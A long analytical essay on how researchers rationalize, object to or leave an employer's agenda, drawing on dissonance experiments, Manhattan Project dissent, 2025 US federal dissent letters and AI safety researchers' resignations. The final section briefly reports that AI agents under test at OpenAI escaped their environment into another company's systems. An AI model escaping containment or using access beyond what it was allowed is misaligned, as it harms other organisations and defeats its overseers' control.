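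The largest test used a different procedure, called induced compliance, in which people argue for something they oppose. In the usual version, students who are against higher tuition fees write a short essay in favor of them. Some are told they can refuse, while others are just told to write it. In theory, students who felt free to refuse have no excuse for what they wrote, so they feel more dissonance and move further toward the position in their essay.

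Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper reported such a result in 1983 with 30 students, ten to a group. Their effect was 2.4 standard deviations, several times the size of a typical finding in social psychology. In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (2024), Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues repeated the experiment with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories in 19 countries. They planned a sample large enough to detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations.

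In nearly all the laboratories, participants stated their opinion at least a week before writing the essay and again right after it. Earlier experimenters had often asked only afterward and compared the groups, which cannot show whether anyone's opinion changed. Many had also excluded participants who refused to argue for the side they opposed, sometimes a fifth of a group. People with the strongest convictions are the most likely to refuse, so excluding them makes opinions look easier to change. Vaidis and colleagues included those who refused in the main analysis, and found the same pattern of results without them.

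Participants who were told they could refuse changed their opinions no more than those who were given an instruction. But participants who argued for the unwelcome policy ended up viewing it more favorably than those who wrote about something neutral.

Arguing for a position does seem to shift people toward it, at least for a few minutes, but the evidence that dissonance explains the shift has not held up. A simpler explanation is that people who have to list arguments for one side think of some good ones and then find them hard to dismiss. A defender of the theory could answer that the instructed participants did not feel compelled enough. On a scale from 1 to 9, they rated their freedom to decline at 4.44, against 6.50 for those who were told they could refuse, so many of them may also have felt some dissonance. That answer would save the theory but weaken the older experiments, many of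 which relied on the same contrast.

In *When Replication Fails*, their 2024 reply to commentaries on the study, Sleegers and his coauthors argued that the problem extends beyond one procedure, because much dissonance research uses samples too small to be reliable. They did not retest Aronson and Mills, so effort justification has not been tested in a trial of that size.

The surviving result matters more for a research laboratory than the failed one, because doubters there write grant proposals, show visitors around and answer critics. If five minutes of one-sided argument can change a student's opinion slightly, years of it might change a researcher's a lot, whether or not she could have refused the task, though it might also have no lasting effect, as with Thomson.

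### A country that is hard to leave

Aronson and Mills varied how hard it was to join a group, while Laurin, Shepherd and Kay (2010), in *Restricted Emigration, System Inescapability, and Defense of the Status Quo*, varied how hard it seemed to leave, which is closer to Anton's difficulty. In the first of their three experiments, people who read that their country was hard to leave defended it more strongly, even on subjects unrelated to emigration, such as relations between men and women. They used the second to argue that people were motivated to defend the country and had not just drawn a conclusion from what they read. In the third, they found a similar effect with the participants' own university, which is more like an employer than a country is.

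The Association for Psychological Science's *People Who Cannot Escape a System* describes one of these experiments, which involved 28 Canadian women. Half read that leaving Canada would become easier over the next few years, and half read that it would become harder. All then read about inequality between the sexes, including that men's starting salaries were 20 percent higher than women's. The women who had read that leaving would become harder were less likely to blame the inequality on something wrong with the Canadian system.

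With only fourteen women in each group, the groups had to differ by nearly 0.8 of a standard deviation for the result to be statistically significant. If the true effect were 0.43, one estimate of the average in social psychology, an experiment of this size would detect it only about one time in five. Small experiments that reach significance therefore tend to overestimate the effect. The comparison also doesn't show which group's attitudes changed. The women who felt trapped may have become more forgiving, or those who could picture themselves leaving may have felt freer to find fault. The second explanation, in which a better exit option makes people more critical, would suit Hirschman's critics.

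Laurin pointed out that poverty keeps people from leaving a system as effectively as policy does, and that the people a system treats worst may have the strongest motive to defend it. In a laboratory, the agenda's most sincere converts would then be found among staff tied to their jobs by work permits or unpublished results, rather than among star researchers.

### When people resist instead

Other psychologists had long reported that people instead value a freedom more when somebody takes it away, an effect called reactance. In *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012) proposed that people come to accept a restriction if it is absolute, meaning complete, certain and permanent, but resist it if it might still not take effect.

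Their first study had 76 undergraduates read that lower speed limits in cities would improve safety. One group read only this. A second group also read that the government would definitely lower the limits, and a third that it would do so if a majority of officials voted in favor, which was likely. Compared with the first group, students told the change was certain viewed it more favorably (a standardized coefficient of 0.26), and those told it was likely viewed it less favorably (−0.18, just short of statistical significance). Only frequent drivers showed these effects, with coefficients of 0.41 and −0.40.

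Another possible explanation is that people might reasonably infer that a law is good if it is certain to pass, since perhaps nobody opposes it. Laurin and colleagues addressed this in a second study, in which 258 Americans read about a ban on using a cell phone while driving. Half read that the ban would apply in the United States, and half that it would apply in India. Both groups could draw the same inference about whether the ban was wise, but only the first would be subject to it.

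Americans who read that a ban on using a phone while driving was certain cared less about using one if the ban would apply to them than if it would apply to Indians. The gap was roughly 0.8 standard deviations, assuming the eight groups were about equal in size. When the ban might still fail, Americans cared more if it would apply to them than if it would apply to Indians, by roughly 0.5 standard deviations. It made little difference whether the chance of failure was reasonable or quite small.

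The published p-values are too low because the article tests each pair of groups with three degrees of freedom, when a comparison of two groups needs one. With one degree of freedom, the differences between the American and Indian versions remain statistically significant, at about 0.001, 0.04 and 0.03. But two of the three comparisons with Americans who read of no ban are no longer significant, at about 0.06 and 0.10. The evidence is therefore stronger for a difference between certain and uncertain restrictions than for the claim that each moves people away from where they started.

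*Response to restrictive policies* (Laurin, Kay and colleagues, 2013) found that people reacted favorably to an organization's restrictive policy when nobody drew their attention to the restriction, or when somebody did but they were too mentally occupied to think about it. Staff who are rushing to meet a deadline may accept a new agenda that they would have resented in a quieter month.

### Is Anton trapped enough?

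A researcher may be unable to leave her organization, and its agenda may be closed to change. The emigration experiments concern whether people can leave, and the studies of speed limits and phones concern whether a decision can still change. None of them varied both at once.

The distinction helps with a conflict between these experiments and *Taking Voice Seriously*, which predicts that people will combine and win concessions when nobody can leave. Laurin's work seems to suggest that they will persuade themselves to be content instead. But the residents who cannot escape a higher water fee may still get it reversed, since a dictator can back down. We should expect people who cannot leave to defend the agenda most when they cannot imagine it changing, and to fight it when they see some chance of winning. Laurin says in the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Situations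 They’re Stuck With* that there is no point in "hitting my head against the wall" over something that cannot be changed.

By this standard Anton is not fully trapped, because his shares vest in eighteen months and Laurin and colleagues count a restriction with a time limit as nonabsolute. Even if he says nothing, he may stay privately critical because he knows when he will be able to leave. A colleague with the same skills but no vesting date and no prospect of a different permit would be more likely to come to defend the agenda.

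The director has some control over whether staff think the agenda can change. If he reviews it every year, even a small chance of changing it may keep critics from giving up their objections. If he announces that the laboratory is committed to interpretability for the next five years, some critics will leave and others will come to accept the agenda. The laboratory will be calmer, but he will lose his means of finding out whether the critics were right.

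Laurin and colleagues cautioned that some restrictions are so sudden or abhorrent that people will not rationalize them, even if they are absolute. A researcher who expects the agenda to end in disaster may find it that abhorrent. They also cautioned that people's beliefs about a restriction may matter more than the facts. Writing during the Arab uprisings, they suggested that citizens who see similar regimes fall may stop excusing their own. If a rival laboratory abandoned interpretability, Anton's colleagues might rediscover objections they had not raised for years.

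Applying these experiments to research staff is extrapolation. The participants were students and members of the public who reacted to a few paragraphs about traffic or emigration, and most had no professional opinion to give up. A researcher has to reconcile a new opinion with her data and justify it to colleagues who remember the old one. That should make rationalizing harder for her, although she is also better at constructing arguments.

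### Four ways to end up with a defender

A visitor to the laboratory who finds nearly everyone in favor of the agenda should consider explanations that have nothing to do with dissonance.

The staff may have been persuaded. They see results that outsiders don't, and someone who works on a method for three years often finds that her first objections rested on a misunderstanding. If so, their support is good evidence for the agenda.

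The laboratory may also have replaced critics with supporters. If ten of its twenty researchers rate the agenda 3 out of 10 and the other ten rate it 8, the average is 5.5. If six of the critics then resign and the director replaces them with applicants who rate it 8, the average rises to 7, although nobody has changed their mind. Hirschman expected the people who care most about quality to leave first when a better alternative exists, so this will happen in some laboratories without the director intending it.

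A third possibility is that a researcher's opinion of the agenda hasn't changed, but she praises it in meetings because the director decides on promotions. The economist Timur Kuran called this preference falsification and used it to explain why the East German regime looked secure until shortly before it fell. We should rule out all three explanations before concluding that she has rationalized, meaning that she sincerely thinks better of the agenda because she is stuck with it.

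She says the same things in meetings in every case, but her private ratings would differ, especially if somebody collected them before and after she received a good outside offer.

| Explanation | Private rating before the offer | Private rating after the offer, before she decides | Other signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | It rose when new results or arguments appeared. | It stays high. | Well-informed outsiders and colleagues who could easily leave became more favorable at the same time. |
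| Hiring of believers | It was high from the day she arrived. | It stays high. | The average rises as people come and go, while individuals hardly change. |
| Career prudence | It was low all along. | It stays low. | Her public praise fades once she no longer needs the director's favor. |
| Rationalization | It rose when her prospects worsened or the director declared the matter closed, without new evidence. | It falls. | Outsiders who saw the same evidence did not move. |

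The comparison with outsiders is modeled on the American and Indian versions of the phone study. Researchers at another institute could rate the agenda on the same dates as the staff, using the same results. If both groups view the agenda more favorably after a successful experiment, that suggests the results persuaded them. A rise only among the staff, in the week after the director commits the laboratory to the agenda for five years, suggests that they are rationalizing.

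Outside offers are an imperfect test because they don't arrive at random. Recruiters may approach researchers who have already begun to complain, and a rival laboratory will usually argue for its own agenda when it makes an offer. A researcher who accepts also has a new reason to criticize the organization she is leaving. The second rating therefore has to come before she decides, and the offer should ideally come from an employer with no stake in the dispute.

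A change in the rules would provide a cleaner test. Suppose the government lets people on work permits change employers freely. This improves the prospects of Anton and other permit holders but not those of citizens in the same laboratory, who see the same results and have the same director. If the permit holders' average private rating falls from 7.0 to 6.2 and the citizens' falls from 6.8 to 6.7, the new freedom accounts for a drop of about 0.7, provided that the two groups' ratings would otherwise have changed by the same amount. We would not expect persuasion, hiring or prudence to produce such a drop, as long as the ratings are truly private and the same people answer both times.

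Privacy is the weak point of a staff survey, because someone who praises the agenda out of prudence will also praise it on a questionnaire if she suspects that the director can trace her answers. Vaidis and colleagues linked each participant's two ratings with an anonymous code, but in a team of twelve, a few details about age and specialty would identify anyone. An outside body would have to hold the answers and publish only totals, and a small laboratory might have to combine its answers with those of several others.

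Clear evidence that a researcher is rationalizing would mean that their support should count for little in judging the agenda, but it would not show that the agenda is bad. Anton might come to believe in interpretability because he has nowhere else to go, and interpretability might still work. A researcher who worries about rationalizing can write down what she thinks of the agenda and which results would change her mind, before she joins or while she still has other offers. If she later finds herself defending the agenda and none of those results has arrived, she has reason to suspect that she is rationalizing.

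## What have scientists outside AI done when they disagreed with their employer's programme?

In 1957 the sociologist Alvin Gouldner distinguished two kinds of professional staff. Cosmopolitans look to their profession for standards and approval, while locals look to the organization that employs them. A cosmopolitan scientist is better known outside her laboratory and less attached to her employer than a local, so she should find it easier to leave and be more willing to do so. Gouldner thought organizations need cosmopolitans for their expertise and locals for their loyalty, so an employer may lose its best experts if a dispute drives out the cosmopolitans.

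Many scientists don't fit either type, the cosmopolitan attached to a field or the local attached to an employer. Patterson, in *Cosmopolitan-Local*, argued that the two orientations are independent, so someone can be strongly attached to both. Glaser (1963) described highly motivated scientists who had both attachments when their organization's goal resembled that of science, and he traced the split between cosmopolitans and locals to a conflict between the two goals. A dispute over the agenda can create that conflict for people who had never had to choose between their field and their employer.

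Scientists who disagreed with their employer's programme had to choose whether to leave, object or stay loyal in the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime program that built the first atomic bombs, and again in US federal agencies in 2025. Both episodes are well known because some scientists objected, so we can't use them to estimate how often scientists in this position object. But they show what people tried, in what order, and whether the employer then changed course, which few of the employee surveys recorded.

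### The atomic bomb, 1944–45

Many of the Manhattan Project's scientists had joined because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. The physicist Joseph Rotblat had persuaded himself that the Allies needed one only to deter Hitler. He wrote that he "never envisaged that we should use it, not even against the Germans" (quoted in Miller, 2005). By the end of 1944 it was clear that Germany had no bomb, and Germany surrendered in May 1945, but the work continued with Japan as the target. Some scientists objected, first to continuing at all and later to dropping the bomb on a Japanese city without warning.

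Some scientists could leave more easily than others. Rotblat could go back to the University of Liverpool, and many senior scientists had university posts waiting for them. Younger civilians risked losing their draft exemption if they left. Some of the technical staff at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, were soldiers and could not resign.

Secrecy made both leaving and speaking out harder. A scientist who left could not tell anyone why, since doing so publicly would have been a crime. One who stayed could object only to people who already knew about the bomb.

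Rotblat had doubts long before he acted on them. In *Rotblat Account*, he described "a disagreeable shock" in March 1944, when he heard General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say at dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. He kept working because the Germans might still find a shortcut, although he later recalled being "very unhappy" about it (quoted in *Joseph Rotblat*). He resigned when he learned that the Germans had given up. In the summer of 1944, an observer would have seen him working productively and heard no complaints.

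After Rotblat asked to leave, security officers produced a thick dossier that made him out to be a spy, and his belongings disappeared on the train journey home, according to Pugwash History's *Rotblat* (2009). The authorities nearly stopped him from leaving and told him not to discuss his reasons, so his colleagues heard that he was worried about his wife in Poland. Hirschman complained that managers learn little from silent exit, but Rotblat's managers knew why he was leaving and kept the reason from everyone else. Holdren, in *Retrospective*, called him the only scientist to leave on moral grounds, but we would not know about any others who gave family reasons and never wrote a memoir.

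Most of the organized dissent came from the project's laboratory in Chicago. James Franck, a Nobel laureate who worked there, had joined on condition that he could present his views on the bomb's use to someone at the highest political level. He had in effect bargained for voice while he could still stay out. On June 11, 1945, he and six colleagues completed the Franck Report, which argued that the United States would lose the trust it needed to prevent a nuclear arms race if it launched a surprise attack on Japan. They proposed demonstrating the bomb first in a desert or on a barren island.

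Leo Szilard, a member of Franck's committee, then wrote a petition to President Truman. His first version, in early July, drew 59 signatures. He softened it to ask Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender after learning the terms in detail. Szilard and 69 others signed the final version of July 17. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, would not let the petition circulate there.

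Government officials heard the objections and overruled them. Arthur Compton, who oversaw the Chicago laboratory, delivered the Franck Report to the office of the secretary of war and wrote in a note that the committee had overlooked the lives the bomb might save. Within days, a panel of four senior scientists (Oppenheimer, Compton, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence) advised that they saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use. Szilard sent his petition through official channels to protect the signatories. It reached the secretary's office around August 1, but Truman apparently never saw it. Meanwhile, Groves was looking for evidence that Szilard had broken security rules.

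Clark and colleagues' game helps explain why the Chicago scientists had so little influence. Their laboratory had finished most of its share of the work by 1945, so they had time to discuss the bomb's consequences, but the project could also do without them, which means L was low in the game. Groves could not have done without Los Alamos, but few people there considered leaving.

Many of the scientists who stayed had doubts too. Rotblat (1985) recalled in *Leaving the bomb project* that the reason colleagues most often gave him for staying was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some expected it to save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and planned to think about controlling it afterward. Others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. He thought most scientists were not troubled at all and were content to let others decide how to use their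 work.

Robert Wilson, a physicist at Los Alamos, organized a meeting at the laboratory about what the bomb would mean for the world. Oppenheimer came and argued that the world's governments needed to know about the weapon before they set up the United Nations. Wilson went back to work, and many years later he regretted that he had not even thought of leaving when Germany surrendered. A good argument may have persuaded him, or he may have wanted to finish what he had started. Nobody recorded his opinion at intervals, so we can't apply the tests that distinguish persuasion from rationalization.

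On July 12, Compton had the laboratory's director poll 150 of the Chicago scientists on how the United States should use the bomb. Only 15 percent wanted to use it in whatever way was militarily most effective, and 13 percent wanted not to use it in the war at all. The largest group, 46 percent, chose a "military demonstration in Japan" followed by a new chance to surrender. That phrase could mean an explosion over empty land or an attack on a naval base, and Compton, who supported using the bomb, reported that he preferred this option too. The scientists were more critical in private than their public silence suggested, but the question was too vague for their answers to commit anyone to a particular course.

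### The federal declarations of 2025

On June 9, 2025, staff of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, sent their director, Jay Bhattacharya, an open letter called *The Bethesda Declaration* (2025, copy preserved by 27 UNIHTED). They objected to the cancellation of 2,100 research grants, worth about $9.5 billion, and to political interference with peer review. Three weeks later, staff of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published a *Declaration of Dissent* (2025), addressed to their administrator, Lee Zeldin. They accused him of ignoring the agency's scientists to benefit polluters and of dismantling its research office.

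The signers complained of decline, pointing out, for example, that stopping a $5 million study when it is 80 percent complete wastes $4 million. The EPA's press office treated the dispute as a disagreement over the agenda. MS NOW's *EPA scrambles to punish staffers who signed onto anti-Trump ‘dissent’ statement* quotes its announcement of a "zero-tolerance policy" for career staff who unlawfully undermined an agenda that Americans had voted for. Elected governments are entitled to change an agency's priorities, which gave Zeldin an argument that a laboratory director would not have, but that argument was no defence against the complaint that he was disregarding evidence.

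Exit options were probably poor, though I know of no figures on outside demand for these scientists. University research depends heavily on NIH grants, so the cuts the staff objected to also threatened many of the jobs they might have moved to. A hiring freeze made it harder to transfer within the government. Older employees could retire, though, and the EPA signers noted that their agency had offered staff several rounds of resignation and retirement deals. Hirschman described Latin American rulers who similarly encouraged their critics to leave.

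The NIH lost about 4,400 people, more than a fifth of its workforce, according to *Six federal scientists run out by Trump talk about the work left undone*, a KFF Health News article reprinted by Daily Kos. About four in five of those who left retired, quit, transferred or reached the end of their appointments.

Staff expected reprisals for speaking out. TRT World's *'We dissent'* reported that 92 people had signed the Bethesda Declaration by name and 250 anonymously when it came out. The EPA's declaration began with more than 170 named signers and about 100 anonymous ones, according to ClickOrlando's *EPA employees put names to declaration of dissent over agency moves under Trump* (2025). About a quarter of the first NIH signers gave their names, compared with nearly two-thirds at the EPA. The EPA staff had seen three weeks pass without reprisals at the NIH, and Bhattacharya had responded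 that "respectful dissent in science is productive", as Fortune (2025) reported. If this led them to expect the same treatment from the EPA, they were mistaken.

The EPA total soon rose to 424, of whom 197 were anonymous, as Electrek reported. On July 3 the agency put 144 employees on leave and opened an investigation. Staff at other agencies wrote similar letters, and their employers responded quite differently:

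| Agency | What it did to signers | Where they stood in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | It put one on paid leave for about six months and took no action against most. | It had reinstated the one on leave. |
| NASA and the National Science Foundation | They took no disciplinary action. | No change. |
| Federal Emergency Management Agency | It put more than a dozen on paid leave for eight months. | It had reinstated them. |
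| EPA | It investigated about 140, fired some and suspended or reprimanded most of the rest. | The penalties still stood at the end of June, and the signers were challenging them. |

Most of this comparison comes from PEER's *EPA Alone Pursues Discipline Against Federal Workers Who Signed Dissent Letter* (2026). PEER is an advocacy group that represents some of the fired staff, but its account of the EPA's penalties largely agrees with other reports. Similar letters from people under the same president had very different results depending on who ran the agency, so a signer could not have predicted the penalty for speaking from her exit option alone.

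EPA officials had advised against punishing anyone over the dissent letter. The head of the agency's ethics office found no ethics concern, and an agency lawyer warned that dismissals could look like illegal retaliation for protected speech. *Former EPA staff sue over First Amendment firings* (Kaeding, 2026) reported that the agency fired two biologists from its laboratory in Duluth, Minnesota, the day after one of these officials repeated that advice. Both biologists had recently received glowing reviews. Late in 2025, *EPA workers fired over dissent letter appeal to MSPB* (Government Executive, 2025) reported about 15 dismissals, but a letter from 22 senators released in June 2026 gave the number as 20 (Senator Van Hollen's office, 2026).

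Six of the fired employees appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals against dismissal, and their appeals were still pending in May 2026. Fifteen suspended employees filed complaints with another federal watchdog in April. Seven more who had been on probation as new employees sued in the summer. In late September the EPA's union also sued, alleging that the agency had ended the union's contract partly to make the signers easier to discipline, according to Wagner (2026), in *EPA union sues management over contract termination*.

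At the NIH, Bhattacharya met some of the named signers in July 2025, but they said he left most of their concerns unaddressed. A year after the declaration, 39 named and 35 anonymous authors published a follow-up report that described the agency's condition as "coordinated, systematic, institutionalized destruction" (R&D World, *NIH employees warn of 'institutionalized destruction'*). A government spokesperson replied that Bhattacharya remained open to talking with them. This resembles what James Thomson saw in the Vietnam years, when officials listened politely to dissenters and carried on with the war.

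### Weak demand and job protection

Scientists protested far more openly in 2025, when outside jobs were scarce, than in 1945, when physicists were in great demand. Hirschman's captive-member argument could explain this, but so could the difference in law. The Chicago scientists could have gone to prison for publishing their petition, while the federal staff had some constitutional right to publish theirs. Most federal scientists did not sign. By 2026 the Bethesda Declaration had more than 600 staff signatures, according to 27 UNIHTED's *Bethesda Declaration One Year Later*. That is about 3 percent of the NIH's 2024 workforce of 21,100, even counting former employees who signed.

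To separate the effect of weak demand from that of a stronger grievance, we would need to know whether the signers had better or worse prospects than equally unhappy colleagues who kept quiet, but nobody seems to have asked them. In the 1985 study of federal employees, those with better alternatives reported more voice, but that survey took place in a calmer period.

The NIH had already dismissed about a quarter of the signers on the published list or told them that it would lay them off. Overall, it fired roughly 900 people, or about 4 percent of its 2024 workforce. This suggests that people with no job left to protect were much more likely to sign, though they also had more to be angry about. Yet they were hardly more willing to give their names, since they made up about a quarter of both the named and the anonymous signers. Some may have hoped to get their jobs back, or worried about what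 their next employer would think.

At least 18 of the named signers were students or research fellows on temporary appointments, while only a few of the anonymous signers described themselves that way. Most anonymous signers gave no job title, so the true difference may be smaller. But someone who will leave in a year or two has less to lose by angering their employer than a program officer who has worked fifteen years toward a pension.

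Permanent federal employees have stronger protection against dismissal than most research staff. This doesn't improve their exit options, but it makes them less likely to need them. As in the game with persuasion, a lower risk of dismissal should make people more willing to speak up. The EPA signers' experience suggests that protection helps but doesn't prevent punishment. Lawyers for the seven fired probationary employees say that the agency chose their clients because they could not appeal to the board, and that most signers with stronger protection received a two-week suspension or a reprimand.

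We could check this if we knew how many probationers signed by name. The senators' figures imply that the agency also fired 13 permanent employees. If only seven of the 140 people under investigation were probationers, the agency fired all seven and about 10 percent of the permanent employees. If 50 were probationers, it fired about 14 percent of each group, and the permanent employees' protection made no difference to who lost their jobs. Permanent employees would still have had the right to appeal, but an appeal that takes more than half a year is little help to someone who needs a salary.

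The protection is also less secure than it was. Chuzi (2026), in *Article II firings don't erase federal employees' civil service protections*, discusses two recent rulings that rejected the government's claim that the president's power to remove officials overrides civil service law. Neither case involved the signers. Chuzi represents fired employees and has an interest in reading the rulings broadly, but the need to litigate the question would worry anyone deciding whether to sign.

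Protection also did not make the agencies depend on their critics. An administration that wants fewer staff gains from a resignation, so even a credible threat to leave gives staff no leverage. By the logic of Clark and colleagues, nobody in that position should have spoken up to win concessions from the agency. But the signers were also addressing people outside the agencies. Both groups sent copies to Congress, which controls the agencies' budgets, and the publicity reached voters. Some signers also had reasons that did not depend on success. Sarah Kobrin, a branch chief who had spent 21 years at the NIH, said she signed because "I don't want to be a collaborator". Hirschman's later observation that people value taking part for its own sake fits her reason better than any of the bargaining models do.

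Some of the signers later left. Sylvia Chou and Alexa Romberg, who had both signed by name, quit the NIH within eight months and, with other scientists, said publicly that they had resigned in protest. Philip Stewart, a tick researcher, retired two years earlier than he had planned. In KFF Health News' *The People — And Research — Lost in the NIH Exodus*, he said he would probably have stayed if he had thought he could still do useful work there and perhaps protest. Clark and colleagues had criticized Hirschman for supposing that people decide whether to leave by judging how well voice will work, but Stewart did decide that way. He was 60 and could afford to retire, whereas a younger colleague who also thought protest was useless might have stayed and said nothing.

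## What have safety researchers at the large AI companies done?

Philip Stewart could leave the NIH because he was old enough to retire, but most safety researchers at the large AI companies, whose job is to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, could find other work at any age. Rival companies and nonprofits want their skills, and many of them own valuable shares. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offered to buy back up to 20 percent of each employee's shares, capped at $2 million, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. The offer covered anyone with at least two years at the company, including former employees. Someone with $10 million in shares could therefore sell $2 million worth even after leaving.

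The bargaining models predict that safety researchers will get results when they complain, as long as the company needs them. Hirschman's school example predicts that the strongest critics will leave early if another employer has a better agenda, leaving fewer people to complain later. A company might well give in to some critics while others leave.

The public record is a poor sample for testing either prediction. Suppose that 40 researchers object to a decision. Ten privately persuade their managers, ten stay and keep quiet, 15 leave without saying why, and five resign publicly. Newspapers will report the five resignations and none of the ten successes. Private objections usually become public only after something has gone wrong. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Mint's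 *OpenAI fires 3 AI safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential company information* relays a New York Times report that OpenAI staff had warned executives about weak security and monitoring before some of its agents escaped. Those warnings would probably never have become public if the executives had acted on them in time.

### Two threats to leave OpenAI

The clearest credible threat to leave in the record had little to do with safety research. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not always been candid with it. Within three days more than 500 of the company's roughly 770 employees had threatened to follow him to Microsoft unless the directors resigned. Világgazdaság's *Szétesőben az OpenAI, követik Altmant, ha nem lép az igazgatótanács* (2023), a Hungarian report that draws on Bloomberg, gives two reasons to believe the threat.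 Microsoft had assured the staff that it would hire them, and California does not let employers bar people from joining a competitor. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board.

Investors were also pressing for Altman's return, so the staff may not have needed to threaten to leave. A good exit option does not make staff more cautious about AI. Some of the directors who dismissed Altman had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people fear a catastrophe from AI, and the staff used their bargaining power against those directors.

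Six months later, in May 2024, OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and Jan Leike resigned, and the company broke up the Superalignment team they had led together. The team was looking for ways to control AI systems far more capable than people. OpenAI had promised it 20 percent of the company's computing power, but Fortune reported that the team never got it. Leike had disagreed with the company's leaders about its core priorities for some time. After resigning, he wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He called leaving one of the hardest things he had ever done, because the problem he worked on was so urgent.

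Leike tried voice first and then exited publicly. He was soon working at Anthropic, so he clearly had a good exit option. In Clark and colleagues' game, a company ignores an employee with a good exit option only if it values the disputed resources more than keeping him. That fits what happened, but our only evidence of how much OpenAI needed Leike is that it let him go, so we cannot test the theory with his case alone.

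The two episodes involved the same employer and the same law, and both groups could easily find other work. But the first threat came from about two-thirds of the staff, and OpenAI could hardly have continued without them. The second group was a team of about 20, whose work the company could postpone while still selling its products. This supports the bargaining theorists' claim that a credible threat succeeds only when the organization needs the people who make it.

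### Where the critics went

Leike could move to Anthropic partly because other people had left OpenAI before him. Anthropic's founders quit OpenAI to start the company in 2021, and Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up* notes that they cited concerns about governance. Hirschman assumed in his school example that the better school already existed, but here the first critics to leave founded the alternative themselves. This made it easier for later critics to leave.

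Nearly half of the OpenAI staff working on the safety of AGI (AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks) had left by August 2024, according to an estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had quit that April. Fortune (2024), which interviewed him, named eight people who had left besides Leike and Sutskever, including John Schulman, a cofounder. This looks like the early loss of critics that Hirschman predicted. But the estimate comes from someone who quit because he no longer trusted the company, and we would also need to know how many people left OpenAI's other research teams in the same period.

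We also can't assume that everyone who left was protesting. Schulman, who went to Anthropic, said that he wanted to concentrate on alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, and that OpenAI had supported this work. Many others may have left because the work had become unpleasant. Rosie Campbell, a safety researcher who resigned late in 2024, mentioned that the culture had changed since many important colleagues left, according to TweakTown's *OpenAI safety researcher quits amid safety concerns about a human-level AI*. She also thought she could do more for safety from outside the company. Each such resignation makes the job a little worse for those who remain, so a company can lose most of a team after only one or two people leave over its agenda.

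It is hard to tell whether researchers left in protest or because their jobs had become unpleasant, since a company that gives a team too little computing power also makes its work miserable. Their next job may be a clue, because someone who leaves in protest should prefer an employer with different priorities even if it pays less, while someone who is just unhappy should take any comfortable job. A move to Anthropic fits both explanations, since Anthropic offered a safety-minded agenda and valuable shares.

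### The price of criticism

OpenAI had made public exit far more expensive than quiet exit. Since at least 2019, it had required departing employees to promise to keep certain matters confidential and never disparage the company, or lose their vested shares, which were often most of what they had earned there. Kokotajlo refused to sign, putting about 85 percent of his family's net worth at risk.

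The agreement weakened the threat to leave and talk, but not the threat simply to leave, because anyone who signed it could go and keep their shares. It also distorts the record of why people left. One former researcher, when asked why he had quit, answered, "No comment." A researcher who left OpenAI quietly before mid-2024 may have had no complaint or may have had several million dollars at stake.

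Kelsey Piper revealed the terms in Vox in May 2024, just after Leike left. Altman then said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and never would, and the company released former employees from the promise. Publicity led the company to change its policy within days, after five years in which most people who disliked the terms had signed them. But the change affected only how the company treated former staff, which is much easier for a company to change than its research.

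In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a letter asking the companies not to forbid criticism about risks. The Hill reported that six of them withheld their names. Even well-paid people with good job prospects were evidently afraid, perhaps of legal action or of a reputation for disloyalty in a small field.

Some of OpenAI's former staff kept arguing long after they left. NBC Los Angeles' *Ex-OpenAI staffers urge states not to approve ChatGPT maker's restructuring effort* reports that in April 2025 a group including several of them asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the company's plan to leave the control of its nonprofit parent. Twelve former employees also asked to present their concerns to the court hearing Elon Musk's lawsuit over the same plan. The next month OpenAI said that the nonprofit would stay in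 control. The former staff could no longer threaten to quit, so whatever influence they had depended on officials who could block the plan. We cannot tell how much their letter contributed to the outcome, since the officials had their own doubts and Musk was already in court.

Even without a contract, shares can discourage criticism. A former employee who still holds them loses money if she persuades the public or a regulator that the company should slow down.

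### Leaving Anthropic

Until 2026, most of the public resignations had been at OpenAI. In February 2026, Mrinank Sharma, the head of Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned with a letter that warned of a world "in peril". He said he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, but he did not specify why he was leaving, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Tech Brew (2026) reported that he planned to study poetry and become "invisible". His choice suggests that he was tired or wanted to leave the field, since a rival laboratory would surely have hired him.

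Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026 drew far more attention. He accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of racing to build an AI that could improve itself. According to RMF24's Polish report *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji*, he had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic earlier that year because of Anthropic's reputation for caution. He had spent his career on pre-training, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data, rather than on safety research.

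Coxon gave up less than some headlines implied, though possibly still a great deal. Anthropic's staff must work there for six months before any of their stock vests, and he left after four, according to an Axios interview summarized in The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. He therefore forfeited all the stock Anthropic had promised him, none of which he owned yet. The size of his grant is not public, but Anthropic was worth about $1.3 trillion after its first day on the stock market in November, so even a small grant might have made him rich.

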